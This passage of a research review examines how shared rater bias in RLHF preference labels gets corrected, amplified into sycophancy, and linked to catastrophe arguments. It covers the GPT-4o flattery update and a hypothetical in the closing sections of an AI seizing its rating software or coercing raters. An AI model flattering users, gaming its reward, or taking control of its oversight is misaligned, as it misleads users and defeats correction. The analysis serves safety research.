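Some of the improvement probably doesn't come from removing wrong labels. The method that keeps the prompts with the most topics doesn't use the record of which answer won, yet it had the best results in GPT-4o's comparisons on two of the four datasets. The resulting chatbot won or tied 76% of the time on Anthropic-HH and 78% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Cleaning also changes the first stage of training, in which the chatbot imitates the chosen answers. Better prompts and better examples to imitate could therefore improve a chatbot even if every removed label was correct.

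The two measures don't always agree either. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the labels that the whole committee rejected cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27. In GPT-4o's comparisons, the resulting chatbot still had a win-tie rate of 52.5%. If this rate counts ties as successes, as its name suggests, a chatbot can score above 50% without being any better.

A more basic problem is that models both clean the data and judge the outcome. Suppose the six committee members and the scoring model all overrate long answers. The committee would then remove many labels that favour short answers, the chatbot would learn to write longer ones, and its scores would rise even if careful raters liked the new answers less. Yeh and Li reduced this risk by using a scoring model that was not on the committee, and they report similar tests with other scoring models, but a different model helps only if its biases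 differ from the committee's.

Yeh and Li also asked people to compare answers to 50 prompts from Anthropic-HH, and report that these judgments agreed well with GPT-4o's. This agreement makes it less likely that the committee's success on that dataset depends on a quirk of GPT-4o. People and GPT-4o could still share a bias, such as favoring confident answers that nobody has checked.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that preference data have no ground truth. Their benchmark can show whether a chatbot improves by a given measure, but not how many wrong labels a method finds or how many correct ones it throws away. They propose collecting comparisons with partly verified labels so future tests could measure both.

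## What outside information makes a shared bias correctable?

A developer can correct a shared bias when they have information that the bias did not affect. The most direct source is a small set of labels from people who judge carefully. Other sources include an AI model that detects biased labels, knowledge of which feature raters overvalue, a model of what raters believed, and judgments from other AI models. Each of these other sources relies on an assumption about the raters or the answers that may be wrong, and careful labels are usually the only way to check it.

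### A small set of trusted labels

In the example with 1,000 comparisons, the labels were consistent with raters being right on either 20% or 80% of the 300 disputed pairs. An expert can determine which by judging some of those pairs again.

With 100 expert labels, the margin of error on the raters' accuracy is about 8 percentage points if the true figure is 20%, and at most 10 points whatever the true figure is. This is much more precise than necessary to choose between the explanations, since even ten expert labels would point to the wrong one less than 1% of the time.

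Expert labels can correct a shared bias only if the expert doesn't share it and the developer sends the expert enough of the pairs the bias affects. If 100 expert labels cover all 1,000 pairs evenly, only about 30 fall in the group of 300, and the margin of error for that group grows to 14 points. If a bias affects 2% of a dataset, 100 random checks will include only about two affected pairs.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, built trusted labels into the noise-transition approach. Their method, gold loss correction, has three steps:

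1. Train a model on the untrusted labels, so that it predicts what raters record.
2. For each class, average this model's predictions over the trusted examples that truly belong to the class. The averages form that class's row of the transition matrix.
3. Train a new model, using forward correction on the untrusted labels and the ordinary loss on the trusted ones.

Gold loss correction does not have to guess which examples certainly belong to a class, as the anchor-point method does, so it still works when most labels are wrong. One test used sentences from positive and negative film reviews. The researchers kept 5% of the data, about 390 sentences, as trusted and flipped between 0% and 100% of the other labels. Averaged over all flip rates, ordinary training misclassified 50% of test sentences, because it learned the classes backwards at high flip rates, which offset its accuracy at low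 ones. Forward correction with an estimated matrix did no better. Gold loss correction misclassified 25%, compared with 45% for training on the trusted sentences alone.

However, the method estimates one matrix for the whole dataset. In the 1,000 comparisons, with "first" and "second" as the classes, it would estimate the true average flip rate of 0.31 if the expert labels were perfect. As shown earlier, correcting with that rate pushes the model further toward the wrong answer in the 300 pairs. The expert labels help only if the developer uses them to estimate a separate rate for each kind of pair, which would give the correct rate of 0.8 for the 300.

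CleanRM, Pan and colleagues' method for ratings of single answers, uses a small network to guess two error rates for each answer. It then uses those rates to turn each recorded label into an estimate of the true one. With both rates at 0.2, a recorded "good" (1) becomes 1.33 and a recorded "bad" (0) becomes −0.33. Both numbers fall outside the 0-to-1 scale, but for a good answer they average to the true label, 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. The method then matches these estimates with trusted labels on similar answers and adjusts the guessed rates to bring the estimates as close as possible to the trusted labels.

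| Method | Uses trusted labels? | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Gold loss correction | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| CleanRM with a single error rate | Yes | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

*R² on test labels, from Pan and colleagues, with 5% of the training labels trusted.*

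SelectiveRM uses no trusted labels, yet it beat gold loss correction on all three datasets. Evidently, the harm from assuming the same error rates everywhere can outweigh the benefit of trusted labels. However, the errors were simulated, and their rates depended on another reward model's predictions rather than on a feature such as length or tone.

CleanRM also requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1 for every answer. A strong bias can satisfy this. If users mark 90% of good confident answers and 80% of bad confident answers as good, the error rates are 0.1 and 0.8, which sum to 0.9. The correction then magnifies any mistake in the estimates tenfold. For comparisons with one flip rate per pair, the same condition requires a flip rate below one half, which rules out the 300 pairs. Pan and colleagues leave comparisons to future work.

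### An AI judge that looks for biased choices

Some biases are well known from psychology, so an AI model may be able to detect them. In the Linda problem, people read about a former student activist and say she is more likely to be "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than "a bank teller". The first can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask an AI judge for the probability D that a rater's choice reflects such a bias. The comparison then gets the weight

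w = σ(k(θ − D)),

which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry loss. In the main experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a choice with D = 0.3 had a weight of 0.95 and a choice with D = 0.5 had a weight of 0.05.

D describes the choice rather than the question, so a rater who gets a tricky question right keeps nearly full weight. In a small test with 21 questions, weights based on the choice led to 55% correct answers, compared with 9% for weights based only on the question, which was no better than leaving the weights unchanged.

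The main experiment used about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. Each case had a correct answer and a biased one, and the researchers constructed the labels themselves, without human raters.

| Labels for the biased answer, per label for the correct one | Correct after training with a fixed weight | Correct after training with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
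| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

*Figures from Horter and colleagues. Before any of this training, the model answered 42.4% correctly.*

These are large effects, but the weights lie between 0 and 1, so they can reduce a label's influence but never reverse the label. With three biased labels for each correct one, the reward model ranks the correct answer higher only if a biased label has less than a third of the weight of a correct one. In the 300 pairs, where 240 labels favour the longer answer and 60 the shorter, the limit is a quarter. The method gives dissenting raters' labels more relative weight, so it can't help where no rater dissents. A developer who has already reduced several labels per pair to the majority verdict may have discarded the dissenting labels that the method needs.

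The 2026 method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* can reverse an expert's labels because it gives each expert a reliability score that can be negative. But one score per expert doesn't suit people who are right about most pairs and wrong about one kind of pair.

The judge also needed trusted labels. For some biases, the model used as the judge in the main experiment tended to pick the correct answer as the more biased one. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per bias to find these cases, then reversed the judge's scores for them. Twenty examples are enough when the judge is clearly wrong, because a judge with 30% accuracy would look better than chance in under 2% of such samples. After this step, the judge identified the biased answer in 82% of pairs. The result depended largely on the judge's accuracy. The 21 biases on which it was more than 85% accurate improved by over 80 points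 each, while the four on which it was less than 55% accurate improved by at most one point.

In these pairs, the more biased answer is also the wrong one, so the judge's verdicts could have served as labels on their own. Since the comparison was only with fixed and random weights, we don't know whether the original labels added anything. Ordinary preference data are harder because a confident answer may be right, so a judge that detects confidence must also determine whether the rater was wrong to reward it.

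### Subtracting a bias that has a name

A developer who knows which feature a reward model overvalues can try to remove that feature from the score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this by changing the list of numbers that a reward model computes from each answer before scoring it. They gave the model pairs of answers that differed in one respect, such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". Subtracting the average list for one version from the average list for the other gave a direction that represents hedging. They then removed the part of every answer's list that lies along this direction.

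Hedging a correct answer cut the accuracy of five reward models by 22.6% on average. Removing the direction reduced this penalty in all five, and their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. Removing a length direction in the same way lowered this accuracy by 0.8 points, but it improved the answers that four of the five models picked from 64 candidates, in a comparison that controlled for length.

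Several of the newer models ranked short wrong answers above long correct ones, apparently because their developers had trained them not to reward verbosity. This is the opposite of the length bias people usually worry about.

Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer 24 to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this sycophancy without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Agreement is partly a sign of quality, so the same direction carries both the bias and useful information.

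Length can cause the same difficulty. Suppose raters give longer answers an undeserved bonus of 1.5 points, and longer answers are also truly better by 0.5 points on average because they cover more. The reward model learns an advantage of 2 points, and the labels alone don't show how much of it is bias. Subtracting all of it would also remove the 0.5 points that longer answers deserve.

Specifying only the direction of a correction takes less knowledge than specifying its size. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) scores answers on a rubric of named behaviours and uses preference labels to learn how much each behaviour should count. When the labels came from an AI model following a written constitution that discourages sycophancy, the fitted reward still gave points for it. The paper proposes a constraint that prevents undesirable behaviours on the rubric from earning points, but the constraint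 does not determine how large the penalty should be.

### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that successfully correcting for length can make a chatbot worse in another way. They trained a small Llama model with a strong public reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens (word fragments), with four runs at each setting.

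| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |

*Figures from Lamparth and colleagues.*

Answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Training without the length penalty had not changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that caveats add length and reward models already score them lower. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the problem.

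They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can reliably reveal this problem, even if the developer knows every answer's true quality. A simplified example shows why. A chatbot can write a full answer, one without padding, or one without caveats. The reward model scores all three equally, and a length penalty quadruples each shorter version's probability relative to the full one.

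| Version | First chatbot, before | After | Second chatbot, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Without padding | 45% | 72% | 5% | 8% |
| Without caveats | 5% | 8% | 45% | 72% |

The same penalty mostly removes padding from one chatbot and caveats from the other. A fixed test set contains the same answers in both cases, so it gives the same scores. The outcome depends on what the chatbot tended to write before training, which the test set doesn't measure. In the formal proof, four starting models give identical test scores but end in four different states, including a real improvement, a relocated bias and an overcorrection.

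The remedy is to compare what chatbots write after optimisation with and without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two starting models, either with a short training run or by picking the highest-scoring of many candidate answers. The developer should measure true quality and track features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this information is enough to tell the outcomes apart. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found this information reported for none of them.

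One earlier length correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a chatbot chooses between, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this negative correlation was stronger than the correlation before the correction.

The remedy can only rule out substitution among the features the developer tracks. It also requires a measure of true quality. An answer key provides one for trivia questions, but for travel advice or emotional support the developer would again need trusted labels.

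### Working out what raters believed

A rater may have sensible values and still reward the wrong answer because of a false belief about it. In an early experiment, an AI was supposed to make a simulated robot hand grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that if a developer knows the person believed the hand had grasped the ball, the approval still shows that grasping is good.

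In 2024, Lang and others represented a belief as probabilities over everything the AI might have done. Lang and Forré later considered this unrealistic for people. In their model, a person notices features and believes each is present to some extent. The person's feedback is the sum of these believed amounts, each multiplied by how much the person values the feature.

Suppose a rater values accuracy and clarity, cannot check facts, and takes confidence as a sign of accuracy:

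| Answer | Actual accuracy | Believed accuracy | Clarity | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and false | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Hesitant and true | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 3.2 |

If a is the value of accuracy and c is the value of clarity, the amounts the rater believed give a + c = 5 and 0.4a + c = 3.2, so a = 3 and c = 2. By the rater's values, the true answer is worth 5 and the false one 2, which reverses the recorded preference. A developer who used the actual amounts would get c = 5 and a = −1.8 and conclude that the rater dislikes accuracy.

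This calculation reverses a shared bias without any expert labels on the pairs, which none of the cleaning methods could do. But it works only if the beliefs vary enough. If the rater had believed both answers fully accurate, both would have scored 5, and the developer would know only that a + c = 5. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the beliefs about what the rater saw linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur.

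The calculation also requires the developer to know what the rater believed. If the developer assumed the rater believed the hesitant answer's accuracy was 0.8 instead of 0.4, the same scores would give a = 9 and c = −4. And if the rater had checked the facts and just liked confident answers, the calculation would produce a preference for accuracy that the rater didn't have. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify human beliefs exactly. They show that a more flexible model can sometimes replace the true one, and suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models. Their work is theoretical and includes no test with raters.

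### Asking other AI models

Using several AI judges is cheaper than hiring experts, and a committee of reward models gave the best results when Yeh and Li cleaned real preference labels. But a committee can correct raters only if its members do not make the raters' mistakes. The members also must not all make the same mistakes, and recent evidence on this second condition is discouraging.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares groups of judges on 400 pairs from RewardBench:

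| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs about safety, majority voting slightly reduced accuracy, from an average of 71% for the individual models to 68%.

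Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmark. Suppose 4% of its reference labels are wrong and three judges each make independent errors on 4% of pairs. Measured against those labels, each judge would appear 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.46, because all three would usually be marked wrong wherever the reference label is wrong. Similarly, a developer whose committee disagrees with the raters can't tell from the disagreement alone which side is biased.

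Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. They all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Better ways of combining the votes, including Dawid-Skene, closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved. Asking one model repeatedly is worse still. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made of copies of one small model. Going from one vote to five raised their accuracy from 46% to 48%.

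Kohli's study counted a judgment as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. A model that avoided a bias shared by most people would have been marked wrong, so the study can't show whether AI judges escape human biases. The closest evidence, an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues on isolated features, is mixed. The models shared the human raters' preference for structured answers, choosing them 89.5% of the time, but they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness or jargon. None of these studies measures how often AI judges and raters make the same mistake on the same preference pair, which is what a developer would most need to know.

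*Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small trusted set to measure the judges' accuracy and find their shared errors before relying on their votes. AI judges can then reduce the number of trusted labels needed, but Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and others that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the required number of true labels by more than half.

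**Weak-to-strong generalization** occurs when a capable model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms the supervisor. Burns and others at OpenAI found in 2023 that this often happens. But on preference data for ChatGPT's reward model, ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on good labels.

In an image test by Hendrycks and colleagues, a weak classifier supplied labels that were 40% accurate, yet a network trained on them, with 1% trusted labels and no correction, reached 72% accuracy. The researchers had drawn each label at random from deliberately flattened predictions, so many of the errors were scattered and the network could average them out. A shared preference for length pushes labels in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it, and a more capable model can learn it at least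 as easily as a weak one.

**Unsupervised elicitation** uses no human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and others (2025) search for a set of labels that are logically consistent and easy for a pretrained model to predict from one another, then train the model on them. On three tasks, including one with preference data, they report better results than with crowdsourced labels. Raters' bias cannot enter through the labels, since raters don't supply them. But the model learned from human writing and may have absorbed similar tastes, and "the longer answer is better" is also a consistent rule that makes every label easy to predict from the others. The search can find a concept already prominent in the model, but it cannot determine whether careful raters would use that concept.

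## How much harm does the remaining bias do?

A shared bias can become much stronger in a chatbot's behaviour than it was in the labels, because training pushes the chatbot toward answers the reward model scores higher. The damage depends mostly on how large the worst scoring errors are and whether anyone can detect them. Some writers think the damage could be catastrophic if the AI is very capable, but that conclusion depends on further assumptions about how such an AI would behave.

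### From 80% of labels to 98% of answers

Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer to a question, and the chatbot can either agree or correct the user. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of

log(0.8 / 0.2) = log 4 = 1.39.

Training on these scores multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by e^(1.39k), or about 4^k. The optimisation strength k is 1/β, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A chatbot that agreed half the time before training agrees 80% of the time at k = 1 and 98.5% at k = 3.

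| Labels that favour agreeing | Score gap | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (strong shared bias) | 1.39 | 80% | 98.5% | over 99.99% |
| 56% (weak shared bias) | 0.24 | 56% | 67% | 92% |
| 26% (uniform noise, ε = 0.2) | −1.05 | 26% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 10% (no errors) | −2.20 | 10% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

*Share of the trained chatbot's answers that agree with the user, starting from 50%.*

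The 56% row matches the largest single-feature effect that Sharma and colleagues found in hh-rlhf. Even that bias produces agreement in 92% of answers at k = 10, the strength in the earlier DPO example with β = 0.1. Real training usually stops short of the exact solution, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

In the last two rows, 90% of careful raters prefer the correction. Uniform noise halves the score gap but leaves the correction ahead, so stronger optimisation still improves the chatbot. A developer could cancel the noise on this pair by raising k from 1 to 2.1. If a shared bias has reversed the gap, the same increase makes the chatbot worse.

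The effect also depends on the starting model. If that model agrees with the user 5% of the time, the strong bias raises the rate to 17% at k = 1 and 77% at k = 3. If it agrees 0.1% of the time, the rate rises to only 6% at k = 3.

### Which behaviours does training amplify?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend this calculation to many possible answers with different scores. They give each answer the weight e^(kr), where r is its score, and prove that

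change in how often a behaviour occurs = covariance of the behaviour with the weight / average weight,

with both quantities measured on the starting model's answers. In the first example at k = 1, agreeing answers have a weight of 4 and corrections a weight of 1. The covariance is 0.75 and the average weight is 2.5, so agreement rises by 0.3, from 50% to 80%.

Under weak optimisation, only the average scores of corrections and agreeing answers matter, but under strong optimisation a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.15, and training at k = 1 reduces agreement from 50% to 42%. At k = 3, training instead increases agreement to 95%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are charming ones. A developer who tested only mild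 optimisation would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

To connect the scores to the labels, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic. They take pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction, convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, and average over the pairs. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the mean score of the agreeing answers minus that of the corrections, so weak optimisation will push toward agreement if the average is positive and toward correction if it is negative. If the model fits only roughly, a positive average must be large enough relative to the model's errors to guarantee a push toward agreement.

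A simple majority of labels for agreement is not enough to make the average positive. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) = −0.09.

Weak optimisation therefore reduces agreement slightly. This exception offers little protection, because once k exceeds about 0.1 in this example, training has suppressed enough of the terrible answers that agreement rises overall, reaching 57% at k = 1.

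### How often do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on factual questions in which the user hints at an answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. The reward models gave the supportive answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The largest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, did no better than the smallest, with 0.4 billion.

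On the other 60 to 70% of prompts, optimisation should make a chatbot more truthful. The researchers tested both predictions with best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a chatbot and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model scored it higher and fell on the others. The chatbot was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

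The best-of-N test used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to pick the answers. It shows that a tilt measured on one model's answers predicts what happens to another model's answers, which can warn a developer before training. The experiment did not examine the human labels, so it does not show that the raters caused the tilt, and the tests on jargon showed that a reward model can be more biased than people are.

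The 30 to 40% figure is also uncertain. The supportive answers may have sounded warmer or more assured, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length. One of their prompt templates has the user suggest the correct answer, so some of the measured agreement may be correct. They also point out that companies often use much larger reward models than those tested.

### A penalty that stops the amplification

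Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/k) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections),

or zero if the result is negative. They prove that this penalty changes the trained chatbot as little as possible while keeping agreement at or below its starting level. In the first example, λ is 1.39, which cancels the score gap exactly. In the example with charming answers, it is 0 at k = 1 and 1.0 at k = 3, so a developer who increases the optimisation strength has to recalculate it.

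The penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement and a way to know that the user is wrong. Both are difficult because people often imply their beliefs, and a chatbot under training may produce wording that the detector misses. A separate penalty for each prompt would also take too many resources, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. Agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

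Even a perfect penalty only preserves the starting model's behaviour. If that model agreed with half of users' mistakes, the trained model could do the same. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. A test of the penalty would also have to check for new faults, since removing one bias can strengthen another.

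### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

The best-known case in a deployed product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

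The checks before launch did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It later called this decision "the wrong call". Measuring whether users like a model's answers cannot reliably detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic model gives users answers they like.

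OpenAI noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and began a full rollback the next day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

This account fits the amplification theory, but it can't establish how much of the change came from biased ratings, because OpenAI shipped several changes together and published no experiment that separated them. The thumbs ratings also judged single answers rather than pairs, and they came from the people who had written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that bias is strongest in ratings from these people because they may favour an answer that repeats their own mistake.

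### Can a slightly wrong reward be disastrous?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a much stronger claim in item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best model of their ratings also predicts the errors. An AI that perfectly learned and then perfectly maximised the ratings would seek out the cases in which raters are wrong, which Yudkowsky says would be fatal. The list concerns problems that people are not on course to solve in time, but it does not claim that they are unsolvable in principle.

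The first half of the argument is consistent with the earlier result that a model fitted to the labels learns true quality and any shared bonus together. The second half is more controversial, because many systems work well with somewhat inaccurate measurements.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023), Eli Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic rather than just losing some value where it is wrong. John Wentworth answers that a slightly wrong reward is fine if it is approximately right everywhere, but that the danger comes from situations in which ratings are nowhere near what people want.

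A simple bound supports Wentworth's distinction. Suppose each answer's score is its true score plus an undeserved bonus between 0 and 1.5. However hard a developer optimises, the highest-scoring answer can be at most 1.5 points worse in true score than the best one available, because a worse answer would need a bonus above 1.5 to score highest. The chatbot may still give the wrong kind of answer almost every time, but the loss in quality on each answer is limited.

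The bound isn't reassuring when raters can't see the harm. If they don't notice that a medical answer recommends a dangerous dose, the undeserved bonus is as large as the harm they missed. Bradley-Terry points are also a poor measure of how much the difference between two answers matters, because they measure how consistently people prefer one to the other. Nearly everyone might prefer an answer without spelling mistakes, but the difference rarely matters much.

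Wentworth then considers a more capable AI that plans ahead. When the highest-rated action in training isn't the one with the best outcome, an AI that aims for high ratings earns more reward than one that aims for good outcomes. Wentworth therefore expects training to produce an AI that aims for high ratings. With enough power, such an AI might take over the software that records the ratings or force the raters to approve.

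Tyre replies that training would punish any attempt to harm raters, and that an AI might learn that hurting people is bad long before it understood how its ratings worked, and keep that aversion. Wentworth answers that an AI with an accurate picture of its training would know that attacking simulated raters would earn it a bad rating from the real ones, but that attacking the real ones would not. Tyre finds this reasoning plausible but remains wary of forecasts about superintelligence, partly because GPT-4 turned out differently from what such arguments suggested.

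Wentworth also concedes that item 20 does not show that training will produce an AI of this kind. The item only describes what would happen if an AI optimised hard for human ratings. The GPT-4o episode is evidence that training can reward pleasing people at the expense of helping them, but not that a model formed a plan to control its ratings.

### Do networks tolerate wrong labels anyway?

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024) is an invented conversation between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia cites experimental evidence that neural networks can learn well from data in which most labels are wrong, and asks why biased ratings would do more than make an AI perform a little worse.

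In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 random labels for every correct one to a set of handwritten digits, and a network trained on them still classified 91% of test digits correctly. The network could still learn because the correct label remained the most common. Among 100 random labels, each of the ten digits appears about 10 times, so the true digit has about 11 labels and every other digit has about 10.

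Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong digits more common than others, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed about the same until the most common wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

In comparison data, adding 100 random labels for each correct one gives, on average, 51 labels for the better answer and 50 for the worse, a flip rate of 49.5%. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, certain networks can reach the best possible accuracy under uniform noise if the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. Comparisons have two classes, so their limit is one half.

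These results do not cover a shared bias that makes most raters wrong. In the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, the errors could depend on the digit but not on the particular image. Suppose instead that a fifth of all 1s are slanted, and people label 60% of the slanted ones as 7. Only 12% of the 1s are then mislabelled, far fewer than in the experiments, but a network that can recognise a slant will learn to call every slanted 1 a 7. The same happens with the 300 disputed pairs in the example with 1,000 comparisons.

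An image classifier also faces a fixed set of test images, whereas a chatbot under training produces its own answers and repeats those that score well. Suppose a reward model overrates 1% of a chatbot's answers and scores them above all the rest. A test on randomly chosen answers would find an error rate of 1%, but best-of-N selection with 100 candidates would return an overrated answer 63% of the time.

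### What might limit the damage?

Simplicia also has arguments that don't depend on random noise. One is based on a video-game AI that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training games was enough to teach the intended behaviour. By analogy, a few trusted labels on well-chosen cases might correct a reward model. Doomimir objects that developers would have to foresee the failure, and that doing so becomes essential once an AI is powerful enough that its first serious mistake can't be undone.

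A model might also learn what raters mean by a good answer rather than how to predict their verdicts. In the comments on the dialogue, Davis discusses Paul Christiano's example of a video that offers $100 to anyone who labels it an apple. A system that predicts people's labels might call the video an apple, but one that shares their concept of an apple would not. Simplicia thinks it is an empirical question which kind of system training produces. But even if a model starts with the right concept, training still pushes it toward predicting the labels, because the right concept fits them worse wherever most raters are wrong.

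Strong optimisation may also increase true quality faster than error. One commenter on the dialogue between Tyre and Wentworth had proved theorems about this with Drake Thomas. The commenter describes a score that is the sum of true value and an error. If extremely good answers are more common than extremely large errors, selecting for higher scores keeps raising true value. Another commenter objects that the theorems assume that value and error are independent, which is unlikely when the error comes from a different goal. Shared bias gives some reason for the same doubt, because a confident tone may inflate a score most when an answer is false and raters can't check it.

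The most practical reason for hope is that developers can find and reverse mistakes, as OpenAI did within days when its model flattered users. But flattery is comparatively easy to notice because users can see it in their own conversations. Users would not complain about a false claim that both they and the raters believed, so developers would not know to roll back the model.
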